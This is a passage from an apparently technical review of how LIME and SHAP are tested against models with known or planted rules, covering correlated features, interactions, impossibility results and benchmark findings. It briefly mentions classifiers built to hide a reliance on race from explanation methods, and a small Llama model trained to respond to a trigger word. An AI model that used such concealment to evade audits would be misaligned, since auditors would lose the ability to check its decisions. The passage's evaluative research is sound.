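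The effect also appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four measurements in a US health survey, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index got no credit with the background average, but with the conditional average it got some, and the four measurements the model used got less.

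Shapley's dummy axiom gives zero credit to a feature that never changes the set function $v$. Janzing and colleagues explain that SHAP doesn't break this axiom when it credits postcode, which the model ignores, because revealing postcode changes $v$ under the conditional average. The axiom's guarantee therefore applies to the game that SHAP constructs, not to the model that the auditor wants to know about.

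### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of average should depend on whether someone wants to understand the model or the data. They call the background average "true to the model" and the conditional average "true to the data".

In their bank example, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, and set the top-ranked features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much further when the SHAP scores used the background average than when they used the conditional average. The conditional average gave some credit to features the model did not use, and changing those features did not affect its prediction.

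To illustrate explaining the data, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model to predict the response. The conditional average's ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. This resembles a planted-feature test, but they planted the genes in the data and did not establish that the model used them all. Lasso tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group, so the model may not use some of the 40. An explanation that credits an unused gene is wrong about the model, even though that gene affects the simulated response.

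These papers largely agree on which average to use in a test of faithfulness. Janzing and colleagues reject the conditional average for explaining models, as do Sundararajan and Najmi. Chen and colleagues agree that the background average is usually the better choice when the aim is to explain the model itself, and Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) give the same advice in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. The wider argument continues, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial and computes both versions.

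The conditional average is also hard to estimate. Adding even a tiny amount of noise to Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes data would leave no two patients sharing a value, and the conditional average would then split the credit equally among the features. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but the scores depend on how close values must be to count as equal, and nobody has a principled way to choose that distance.

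### Inputs that never occur

The background average and LIME both query the model about people who do not exist, and they do so often when columns are correlated. If 90% of people have matching values for race and postcode, only 5% have a 1 for race and a 0 for postcode, but about 25% of LIME's copies have that combination before weighting.

A perfect copy shows how much this can matter. Suppose that race and postcode always agree, and that the model outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0. Let $a$ be its output for someone with a 1 for race and a 0 for postcode, and $b$ its output for the reverse. No such people exist. For a defendant with two 1s, SHAP with the background average gives

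$$\phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac14(1+a-b), \qquad \phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac14(1-a+b).$$

A model that uses only race has $a=1$ and $b=0$, so race gets ½ and postcode gets 0. If the model uses only postcode, postcode gets ½ and race gets 0. Each feature gets ¼ if the model outputs 1 only when both features are 1, or if it outputs 1 when at least one of them is. All four models give the same outputs for every real person. Their explanations differ only because their outputs differ for combinations of race and postcode that no real person has.

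The background average has to include mismatched inputs, because when two columns always agree, no other input can show which one the model uses. If the experimenter wrote the rule by hand, they chose $a$ and $b$, and an explanation that reflects those values is correct. But a trained network has seen no mismatched inputs, so its $a$ and $b$ are incidental results of training. The attributions then partly reflect those incidental values.

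One established way to avoid such inputs is to remove a feature from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much performance falls. This takes more computation, and Liu and colleagues note that it can mislead when features are highly correlated. If postcode were a perfect copy of race, a model retrained without race would use postcode and perform just as well, so the test would wrongly suggest that the original model did not use race.

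### What a zero for race leaves open

Suppose instead that the model uses only postcode, which agrees with race for 90% of people. LIME and SHAP with the background average both correctly give race an attribution of 0, because the model does not use that column. Yet the model predicts reoffending for 90% of the people whose race is coded 1 and for 10% of the others.

Lenders have practised *redlining*, which means giving worse terms to people in minority neighbourhoods. Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, use this example to distinguish explicit bias, which works through the protected feature, from implicit bias, which works through apparently neutral features such as neighbourhood. They argue that a low SHAP score for a protected feature does not show that the decisions are unbiased.

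The conditional average would give race a score of 0.2 here for a defendant with two 1s. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it could expose a model that relies on a sensitive feature indirectly after its developers have removed that feature from the inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the same kind of score a false alarm. Both are right, because Chen and colleagues are asking about the model's effect, while Sundararajan and Najmi are asking about its mechanism. Comparing the model's predictions for the two groups is a simpler way to study the effect than either version of SHAP.

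Planted-feature tests check only whether a method detects the features a model uses directly. A method could pass every one of them and still assign race zero importance in a model that sorts people almost perfectly by race through correlated features.

### When a feature that the model reads scores zero

A column can get an attribution of zero even when the model uses it. The model below, with invented outputs, uses race and prior convictions, two balanced columns that are unrelated to each other.

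| | Prior conviction | No prior conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Race = 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Race = 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

For a defendant with a 1 for race and a prior conviction, race adds 0.2 to the probability. Among people without a conviction, it subtracts 0.6. SHAP mixes the two effects:

$$\phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac38(0.8-0.6) + \tfrac18(0.1-0.7) = 0.$$

SHAP attributes the full 0.25 to the conviction and none to race. LIME, at its default width, gives race about −0.11, as if race had counted in the defendant's favour. An auditor who relied on either explanation would miss that a different entry for race would have lowered this person's score. Tests that plant a one-feature rule cannot expose this failure, because it occurs only when an effect changes direction from one group to another.

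The extreme case is *exclusive-or*, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two columns is 1. If each column is 1 half the time and the two are independent, knowing one doesn't help predict the output, so the average output stays at 0.5 until SHAP reveals the second. When the prediction is 1, whichever column comes second gets the remaining 0.5. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.25. This is a sensible way to split the credit, and the unused columns get nothing.

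LIME has much more trouble. If the defendant's output is 1, a copy's output is 1 when both columns match the defendant's or neither does. Let $p$ be the weighted chance that a given column matches. When the first column matches, the average output is $p$, and when it doesn't, the average is $1-p$. LIME's coefficient is the difference:

$$\beta = p-(1-p) = 2p-1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}.$$

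*lime tabular* sets the width to $\nu = 0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ columns, slightly narrower than the $\sqrt{0.75d}$ given by Garreau and von Luxburg. With 20 balanced columns, that makes $p$ about 0.511 and the coefficient about 0.022, compared with 0.017 at the wider setting. With 5,000 copies, random sampling alone moves each coefficient by about 0.014, including those of the 18 columns that the model ignores. On these figures, a planted column ranks first only about half the time, and the two planted columns rank first and second about one time in eight.

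The pair becomes harder for LIME to find as the number of columns, $d$, grows, because the coefficient is roughly $0.44/d$ while the sampling noise stays the same. In a table with four columns, the coefficient is 0.11, nearly eight times the noise, and LIME should find the pair easily. Someone with 20 columns could ask for more copies, but would need about 50,000 to make the coefficient five times the noise.

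Narrowing the kernel takes less computation. With 20 columns, reducing the width from the default of about 3.4 to 1 raises the coefficient to 0.24, roughly ten times the noise. But at a width of 0.5, almost all the weight falls on the defendant's own row, leaving LIME very little to fit a line to. The useful range is narrow, and a user who doesn't know that the model contains such a pair has no reason to look for that range. The two-word rules that Bastings and colleagues planted in text pose a related problem.

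### What holds for LIME in general

Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis explains both the easy success on one feature and the failure on exclusive-or. They prove that as the number of copies grows, LIME's coefficients settle on values that a formula gives exactly. The proof assumes numeric columns cut into bins, a model with bounded outputs, and no ridge penalty or feature selection. They show that the default penalty makes almost no difference at ordinary widths. For a very wide kernel, the formula reduces to

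$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z) \mid z'_j = 1\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z) \mid z'_j = 0\bigr],$$

the average output for copies that match the defendant in column $j$, minus the average for those that don't. For a model that reads one column, the width drops out and this difference is exact at any setting. For exclusive-or, a very wide kernel makes it zero. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, because small ones can shrink coefficients to nothing or flip their signs. That is reasonable advice for many models, but it makes a rule like exclusive-or harder to find.

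The formula depends only on the defendant's bins, so two people in the same bins get the same explanation even if the model treats them differently. Suppose a model outputs 1, predicting reoffending, for everyone under 25 and 0 for everyone else, and LIME's age bins are under 22, 22 to 27, and two older ones. If three fifths of the copies in the second bin are under 25, the coefficient for "age between 22 and 27" is $0.6 - \tfrac13$, or about 0.27. A 23-year-old and a 26-year-old both get this coefficient, but its sign is correct only for the 23-year-old. A test that checked only the ranking would still count the 26-year-old's explanation as a success, because age comes first.

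LIME can also miss a planted numeric feature. If the output increases linearly with a column, LIME's coefficient for that column is the slope times the difference between the average value in the defendant's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a linear model with ten evenly spread columns and an input near the middle of each. With four bins per column, the coefficients were clearly different from zero. When they used five bins on the same model, the input fell into the central bin of each column, where this difference is close to zero, so every coefficient dropped to about zero.

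SHAP does something similar. For a linear model, with the background average as the baseline, it gives each column its slope times the defendant's distance from the mean, so a defendant of average age gets 0 for age, however steeply the output rises with age. This zero is defensible. Janzing and colleagues argue that an average value does not help explain why a prediction differs from the average. LIME's zero is harder to defend because it depends on the number of bins. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) had already shown, for a simplified version of LIME, that changing one parameter can make important features disappear.

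### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general negative result, which applies to SHAP and every other method that satisfies completeness and linearity. *Completeness* is another name for local accuracy. *Linearity* requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem does not cover LIME, which lacks completeness.

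In their set-up, a user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near one input. One might be that small changes in a feature never affect the output, and the other that they affect it by at least some amount $\varepsilon$. *Specificity* is the user's chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and *sensitivity* is the chance when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

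$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin, which scores 0.5 on each, does just as well.

If a model uses only age, completeness forces age's score to equal the prediction minus the average output. Suppose a defendant is 40 and the model's output is the same for all ages between 35 and 45. Changing the output for teenagers shifts the average, which can give age almost any score without changing the model's behaviour near 40. Conversely, if the output rises steeply between 35 and 45 but equals the average at 40, age scores zero. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

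The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, that the background includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the possible models include certain piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The proof could be extended to features with more than a few distinct values. The theorem applies to the brightness of a watermark's individual pixels, but not to a watermark treated as present or absent, or to a race column coded 0 or 1. It therefore does not contradict the 0.486 that SHAP correctly gives a planted binary column.

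The theorem limits what a user can infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory leaves open the possibility that training rarely produces such models. They do prove an average-case result for a very simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable backgrounds, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope there more than a quarter of the time.

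They also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the features with large attributions were the ones that affected the output most. SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method performed close to chance. This is fairly strong evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of small changes. It bears less directly on planted features in tables, because the experiment left out categorical columns and its version of LIME sampled altered copies of the input from a narrow bell curve around it instead of using LIME's default bins.

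Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly instead of using attributions. For one feature and a model whose output cannot change faster than the feature does, their formula implies that five random queries have at least a 92% chance of detecting a change in output of more than 0.01 within a range of 0.05. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten features together need about 20,000. A binary column like race needs only one extra query per defendant, with that entry changed and everything else kept the same. Comparing the two outputs gives 0.2 for the defendant in the invented table, where SHAP assigned race a value of 0, and 1 for either column of the exclusive-or rule.

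## Tests on tabular models with a known rule

The simplest test on tabular data uses a classifier that depends only on one sensitive column. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) wrote such classifiers for three public datasets in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*.

| Dataset | Rows | Only column the classifier uses |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race (51.4% are African-American) |
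| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Percentage of white residents (from 2.68% to 99.63%) |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Gender (69% are male) |

Slack and colleagues ran LIME with its binning switched off, and Kernel SHAP with ten cluster centres as the background distribution. In theory, the one column that matters should come first in every explanation, and it does in the published examples. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the other features an average of 0.0. A SHAP explanation from the same dataset also showed race as the only important feature. Slack and colleagues use bar charts to show how often the sensitive column came first, but give no percentages in the text.

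If the software handled race as a number, a coefficient of 0.42 is about the size to expect from a rule that race decides completely. When LIME doesn't bin a numeric column, it adds normally distributed noise to the column and fits a straight line to the classifier's outputs. If those outputs step from 0 to 1 in the middle of the noise, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.40 per standard deviation. The sign depends only on how the column and the classes are coded.

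Models built to hide such reliance have escaped both methods, so a pass on a cooperative model is no guarantee for an uncooperative one.

### Rules that combine several features

Lee and colleagues use their XAI-Units networks to test one kind of rule at a time. In the interaction unit, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight on a numeric one. For example, a person's age group might change how much salary counts towards a credit score. In the cancelling unit, one feature cancels the effect of another. For example, a normal temperature might lower a patient's predicted risk of death unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

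Each network has ten features, plus ten cancelling ones in the cancelling unit. Lee and colleagues compared the attributions for 1,000 test points with the scores they had calculated from each rule. The error is the average squared difference, so 0 means a perfect match. They repeated the test on trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each cell below gives the error for the hand-built network, then for the trained one, averaged over five runs.

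| Rule | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Shapley value sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000, 0.001 | 0.000, 0.002 | 0.000, 0.001 |
| Interaction | 0.099, 0.104 | 0.128, 0.131 | 0.073, 0.074 |
| Cancelling | 0.179, 0.253 | 0.470, 0.574 | 0.055, 0.068 |
| Logical AND | 0.064, 0.072 | 0.355, 0.187 | 0.010, 0.045 |
| Logical OR | 0.064, 0.063 | 0.352, 0.180 | 0.010, 0.034 |

The LIME column shows results with ordinary linear regression. LIME with Lasso did better on cancelling features, with errors of 0.092 and 0.113, but slightly worse on weighted sums. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which features can be added.

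The errors for AND are worse than they look. The network outputs 1 if all ten features are true and −1 otherwise. When $k$ features are false, the correct explanation splits the difference of 2 equally among them. An explanation that gave every feature zero would therefore have an error of

$$\frac{k}{10}\left(\frac{2}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{0.4}{k},$$

which averages about 0.09 over all combinations of true and false. On the hand-built network, LIME did only a little better than this blank explanation, and Kernel SHAP's error was nearly four times as large.

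Lee and colleagues attribute these results to LIME and Kernel SHAP both fitting a linear model to a nonlinear rule. That explains LIME's results well, but Kernel SHAP's large error most likely comes from using too few samples. Its regression returns exact Shapley values for any model if it includes every string of ones and zeros. Exact values would split the credit for AND equally, and Shapley value sampling came close to doing so. When the planted rule is a weighted sum or uses a single binary column, a linear model fits every altered copy perfectly, so even a small sample gives the right answer.

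### When an exact Shapley value counts as an error

For cancelling features, SHAP would show some error even with perfect sampling. Suppose that a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk by 0.2, and that a fever drug cancels this. Lee and colleagues' correct scores are −0.2 for the temperature and +0.2 for the drug. The exact Shapley values are −0.1 and +0.1, because in half of the orders in which the features can be added, the drug comes first and neither feature changes the output. Both pairs of scores add up to the same prediction, and there seems to be no good reason to count either as a mistake. The interaction unit has the same problem. The errors in these two rows therefore reflect both bad estimates and a different way of sharing credit.

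Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoid this dispute. Their models are sums of separate terms, such as

$$F(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1},$$

in which two further features, $x_2$ and $x_3$, do nothing. If a term uses two features, they add up the explanation's scores for both before comparing the total with the model. How the explanation splits the credit within the pair then doesn't matter.

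They generated 2,000 such models and also trained additive models on real data. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if the explanation and the truth point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

| Data and model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit data, smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
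| FICO credit data, neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices, smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |

SHAP's near-perfect results are less impressive than they seem, because local accuracy requires the scores within each group of linked features to add up to that group's contribution, measured from the background average. Exact SHAP values would therefore always have zero error here. On the synthetic models, SHAP's error still grew with the number of features, interactions and features per interaction. Carmichael and Scheirer blame the failures of these methods on assumptions such as independent features and local linearity. Those assumptions cannot explain SHAP's error under this scoring, so the growing error must come from estimating the values.

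LIME is at a disadvantage in this comparison. Carmichael and Scheirer turn its coefficients into contributions by multiplying each one by the feature's value, which works only if the model is a straight line through zero. For a term $x^2$ at $x=3$, the true contribution is 9, but multiplying the accurate slope of 6 by 3 gives 18. LIME also failed to return explanations for many of the synthetic models, and those it did explain were the simpler ones, so its average error appears to improve as the number of features grows.

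### When the correct answer is a slope

Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generates synthetic classifiers from known rules, so that each explanation can be compared with the actual reason for the decision. Guidotti objects to the common practice of checking only whether an explanation's simple model reproduces the classifier's decisions, because the simple model can do so for the wrong reasons.

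For classifiers built from a formula, that reason is a set of slopes, which are the formula's derivatives at the nearest point on the classifier's decision boundary (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*). SHAP does not measure slopes, and it can give a feature a score of zero even where the slope is steep.

In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) used classifiers of this kind to compare LIME and Kernel SHAP with their own new method. They report the cosine similarity between the explanation and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the two are at right angles. For each number of features, they explained 2,048 inputs to each of five classifiers.

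| Features (of which used) | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (4) | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| 8 (8) | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| 16 (16) | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 32 (16) | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 64 (16) | 0.054 | 0.030 |

With 16 or more features, both methods did very badly. The new method's score also fell, from about 0.6 with four features to 0.08 with 64, so the task itself gets much harder as features are added. SHAP's score of 0.03 here conflicts less than it appears to with its near-perfect score in Carmichael and Scheirer's test, because the two tests define a correct attribution differently. A planted-feature test is safer if it checks whether the features the model ignores get low scores, since their slopes and contributions are both zero.

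Rahnama and colleagues derived the correct explanations from simple trained models whose workings people can read. Across 40 tabular datasets, LIME and SHAP were accurate for linear regression but often failed for two simple classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes. The number of samples, correlated features and categorical features could all affect accuracy, but the size of the effect depended on the model and the explanation method. The most accurate explanations were not always the most robust, so a stable explanation may not be correct.

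### Correlated columns

Liu and colleagues built XAI-Bench to study how correlation between columns affects explanations. They generate the table themselves, so they can set the correlation $\rho$ and calculate conditional averages exactly. They then train a model and replace one column at a time with values drawn from that column's distribution given the others. An explanation scores well if it gives high attributions to the columns whose replacement changes the output most.

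On data with a linear rule and uncorrelated columns, most methods scored above 0.9 out of 1. LIME's score fell by up to about 90% when the correlation between columns reached 0.99. Part of this fall comes from the scoring method, which replaces a column's value with one based on the other columns and measures how much the output changes. When columns are almost copies of each other, the replacement is close to the original value, so the output hardly changes even if the model relies entirely on that column. A correct explanation that ranked the planted column first could then score badly.

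The same issue affects XAI-Bench, which compares attributions with exact Shapley values based on the conditional average, although its software also offers the background average. For a neural network trained on columns with a correlation of 0.5, the attributions' correlation with the exact values was 0.81 for SHAP, 0.71 for LIME and 0.93 for SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed to estimate the conditional average. In Carmichael and Scheirer's test, however, SHAPR did much worse than SHAP. For the smooth-curve model of Boston house prices, its error was 0.111, compared with 0.001 for SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer's comparison is more relevant to a planted-feature test, because the conditional average can assign importance to columns that the model ignores.

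### The background and the number of samples

For the race-only classifier, SHAP's score for race is 0 if everyone in the background shares the defendant's race. With a background of only ten rows, as in Slack and colleagues' experiment, it is worth checking that both groups are present.

One unit in XAI-Units represents cases in which a value of zero is important, such as a heart rate of zero. Lee and colleagues say that an explanation should ideally give such a feature some credit. But they calculate the correct scores by replacing each feature with zero, which changes nothing when the feature is already zero. LIME and Kernel SHAP both had an error of 0.000 on the hand-built network, although neither could credit a heart rate of zero when the reference value was also zero. The feature would get credit if the reference were a typical heart rate.

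The number of altered copies LIME samples matters most when the model combines features. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of that number, so cutting the copies from 5,000 to 200 makes the noise five times as large. LIME often misses the exclusive-or rule with 20 columns even with 5,000 copies, and with 200 the noise would be more than three times the planted columns' coefficient.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used 200 samples per explanation on 32 real datasets, which had 93 features on average and 1,776 at most. Without an extra constraint, 200 samples can't determine a unique linear model with 1,776 coefficients. They conclude that the complexity of the dataset affects the quality of explanations more than the model's accuracy does. They may be right, but part of the effect could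 come from using the same small number of samples for every dataset.

### Explanations of ordinary models

Pereira and colleagues used trained models with no known rule, so they relied on indirect measures. One measure, scored from −1 to 1, checks whether the features with the largest attributions are those whose removal changes the prediction most. They grouped the models by predictive performance and by whether all the models got an input right or wrong. The average score ranged from −0.10 to 0.50 across these groups for LIME, and from 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP. But LIME's explanations were much more stable. In one group of accurate models, small changes to the input altered Kernel SHAP's explanations more than seven times as much as LIME's.

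LIME's stability may only reflect the narrow neighbourhood used in the test. Pereira and colleagues set the neighbourhood's width to 0.1, while the usual default for ten features is about 2.4. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that a very narrow width can shrink every coefficient towards zero, and explanations that are always close to zero hardly change from one input to the next.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026) report more encouraging results in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They trained six models to predict whether shipments of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea, using a table of 5,964 shipments and 47 features. For Kernel SHAP, they used 400 subsets of the features and a background of 25 representative rows. Each explanation therefore required 10,000 queries to the model.

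They first checked their software on a logistic regression. Kernel SHAP matched the exact values to within 0.000005 on the log-odds scale, where that model is linear. This is a good test for programming errors, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on the other five models, because a limited sample is enough when the rule is linear.

For those models, Balfaqih and Arief replaced the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their average values. The predicted probability changed by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. For LIME's top five, the change was 16.3 points. Most of the features were yes-or-no columns, which cannot take an average value, so they repeated the test with values drawn from the real data and found a similar gap. This is decent evidence that the top five contained features that the models used, but it does not show that all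 five mattered or that the most important one ranked first.

The most important features also differed between models. Any two models shared about three of their top five features on average, although their accuracies were within four percentage points of each other. Retraining the same kind of model could also change its list. The smallest neural network kept fewer than three of its top five on average, while the models based on decision trees kept more than four. Balfaqih and Arief interpret the differences between models as real, and the replacement test partly supports this, but a planted rule would settle the question.

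LIME and SHAP sometimes gave the same feature opposite signs. For one air shipment to Nigeria, most of the models had a positive SHAP score for the quantity ordered but a negative LIME coefficient. Both signs can be correct, because the quantity may have made air transport more likely than it would be for a typical shipment, even though ordering slightly more would have made it less likely. Someone looking for a biased feature could mistake the two signs for contradictory evidence about the direction of the bias.

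### Software errors and tests beyond tables

A known rule can also expose a fault in the software. In another XAI-Units network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities. LIME and Kernel SHAP gave these features no credit on the hand-built network and almost none on the trained one. DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input back through a neural network, gave them a great deal, with an error of 62.9.

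Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used library of explanation methods. Captum applied a normalisation step when explaining the final probabilities, but DeepLIFT's inventors recommend it for the raw class scores that precede them. When Lee and colleagues applied the step while explaining the raw scores instead, the error fell to zero.

XAI-Units also includes images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, but Lee and colleagues tested three gradient-based methods on them rather than LIME or SHAP. When the background carried no information about the class, these methods placed about 95% of the attribution on the object for a convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of pixels, and about 70% for a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of an image from its first layer. When certain objects appeared more often on certain backgrounds, the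 shares fell to about 52% for the convolutional network and 55% for the transformer.

The text test used a small Llama language model trained to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". The score was roughly the share of positive attribution on that word. LIME scored 0.018 and Kernel SHAP 0.013. On a second version of the model, trained more aggressively to respond to the word, LIME scored 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and Shapley value sampling 0.67. Removing one token at a time and measuring the change gave a perfect score of 1.00. The second version had lost most of its other abilities, though, and solved only 8% of a set of maths problems, compared with about half for the original model.

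## Tests on text classifiers trained on altered data

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used planted words to test whether explanations help someone choose between two classifiers when one relies more on words that will be useless in practice.

One experiment used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, with separate classifiers for each set and ten artificial words added to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. If the classes are equally common, the average training review contains 1.5 of these words, and a training review containing a given word has a two-in-three chance of belonging to the class where that word is more common. Using the words therefore helps a classifier on the training and validation data but not on the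 test data.

Ribeiro and colleagues then trained pairs of random forests, classifiers that each combined the votes of 30 decision trees. They kept only pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other and whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points. With 320 validation reviews, the first condition requires an exact tie, so validation accuracy could not show which classifier was better.

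A program simulated the users in this experiment. It marked any artificial words in the explanations of a few validation reviews as untrustworthy, counted how many validation predictions those words made untrustworthy, and chose the classifier with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than *greedy word removal*, which deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. LIME did better still when the reviews were selected to cover many important words, especially when only a few reviews were used.

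This test is weaker than it looks. The simulated user recognises every artificial word, so an explanation helps even if it lists the word tenth. The user also judges LIME and greedy removal by different rules. With LIME, it distrusts a prediction only if removing the artificial words would change the prediction of LIME's linear model. Greedy removal gives no comparable weights, so the user distrusts any prediction whose explanation contains an artificial word, however little that word mattered. Some of LIME's lead may come from this difference.

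Another experiment in the same paper measures faithfulness more directly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, and recorded those words. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of them on average. Greedy removal did much worse on decision trees, where deleting a single word often doesn't change the prediction. LIME used 15,000 altered copies of each review, three times the software's default.

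### One stained word or two

Sippy and colleagues got a less favourable result for LIME with data staining, which changes labels instead of adding words. They compared LIME, SHAP and greedy word removal on 50,000 film reviews, 173,000 phone reviews and 555,317 book reviews. On each dataset they trained five types of classifier: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, a small neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. For each dataset and classifier, they drew five random stains and explained 50 reviews per stain.

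LIME, SHAP and greedy removal did not differ significantly with one stained word, so the tests focused on rules that required two words. The three methods still did about equally well on logistic regression. LIME and SHAP beat greedy removal on decision trees, which agrees with the LIME paper. Greedy removal was usually the best method or close to it on random forests, XGBoost and neural networks.

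Sippy and colleagues call this surprising because their rule is an interaction between words, and greedy removal ignores interactions. But greedy removal is well suited to a rule that needs both words. Suppose that a review gets a positive label only because it contains both "cotton" and "candy". Deleting either word from the full review stops the rule from applying, so each word scores highly. If either word were enough, the rule would still apply after one was deleted, and both might score zero. Sippy and colleagues acknowledge that their stains may favour greedy removal, and that the methods might rank differently on images or medical data.

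SHAP did consistently badly on XGBoost, partly, Sippy and colleagues suggest, because they used the model-agnostic version rather than TreeSHAP. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same version did not do badly on random forests. They drew only five stains for each combination, and the 50 reviews that share a stain are not independent tests, so a few awkward word pairs could affect the averages.

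### When a word counts only in company

Bastings and colleagues moved to two kinds of network that people were using for text, an LSTM and BERT. An LSTM reads a text word by word while updating a memory. BERT, a larger network that Google had already trained on a lot of text, compares all the words with one another. They planted made-up words in three datasets: short film-review sentences (SST2, about 20 words each), full film reviews (IMDB, about ten times longer) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

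The planted shortcuts were a single word, a word that affects the label only when another word is present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. To stop the classifier from relying on half of a two-word rule, the researchers also inserted single words from the rule into some ordinary texts without changing the labels.

Real classifiers learn rules like these. Bastings and colleagues mention BERT classifiers that largely ignore the text of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without "out of 10", so a developer who saw only the "3" highlighted would have to guess the rule.

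LIME found single planted words almost every time but was much less successful with pairs. The table gives LIME's precision on BERT, meaning the share of its top one or two words that were planted. Each cell shows the lowest and highest result across the three datasets.

| Altered copies, and what replaces a removed word | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, unknown-word marker | 0.67–0.91 | 0.54–0.80 | 0.44–0.71 |
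| 1,000, unknown-word marker | 0.97–0.99 | 0.58–0.87 | 0.70–0.77 |
| 3,000, unknown-word marker | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| 3,000, BERT's mask marker | 0.93–0.99 | 0.58–0.76 | 0.67–0.78 |
| 3,000, nothing (word deleted) | 0.94–1.00 | 0.59–0.78 | 0.58–0.74 |

A precision of 0.59 for a two-word rule does not mean that LIME revealed the rule 59% of the time. Let $a$ be the share of texts in which both planted words are in the top two, and $b$ the share in which only one is. Then

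$$p = a + \tfrac{1}{2}b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2p - 1 \le a \le p.$$

At $p = 0.59$, the explanation shows the whole rule for between 18% and 59% of texts. The mean rank suggests that the missing word was often far down the list, so a developer who read only the top few words would often have seen only half the rule. For the word in context, a reader of LIME's explanations would have had to read down to about 77th place on average to find both words in a Wikipedia comment, and to 97th in a full film review.

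Bastings and colleagues repeated the test on texts where the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar. They did this because in many texts the rest of the review already points to the same answer as the planted word. Removing that word may then change little, which could make the original test unfair.

### How much LIME's settings matter

Increasing the number of altered copies from 100 to 1,000 improved the results considerably, particularly for long texts, which have too many words for 100 copies to separate their effects. For ordered pairs in full film reviews, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.70. Tripling the number of copies to 3,000 raised it only to 0.71. More sampling therefore removes the noise, but a linear model still cannot represent an interaction well.

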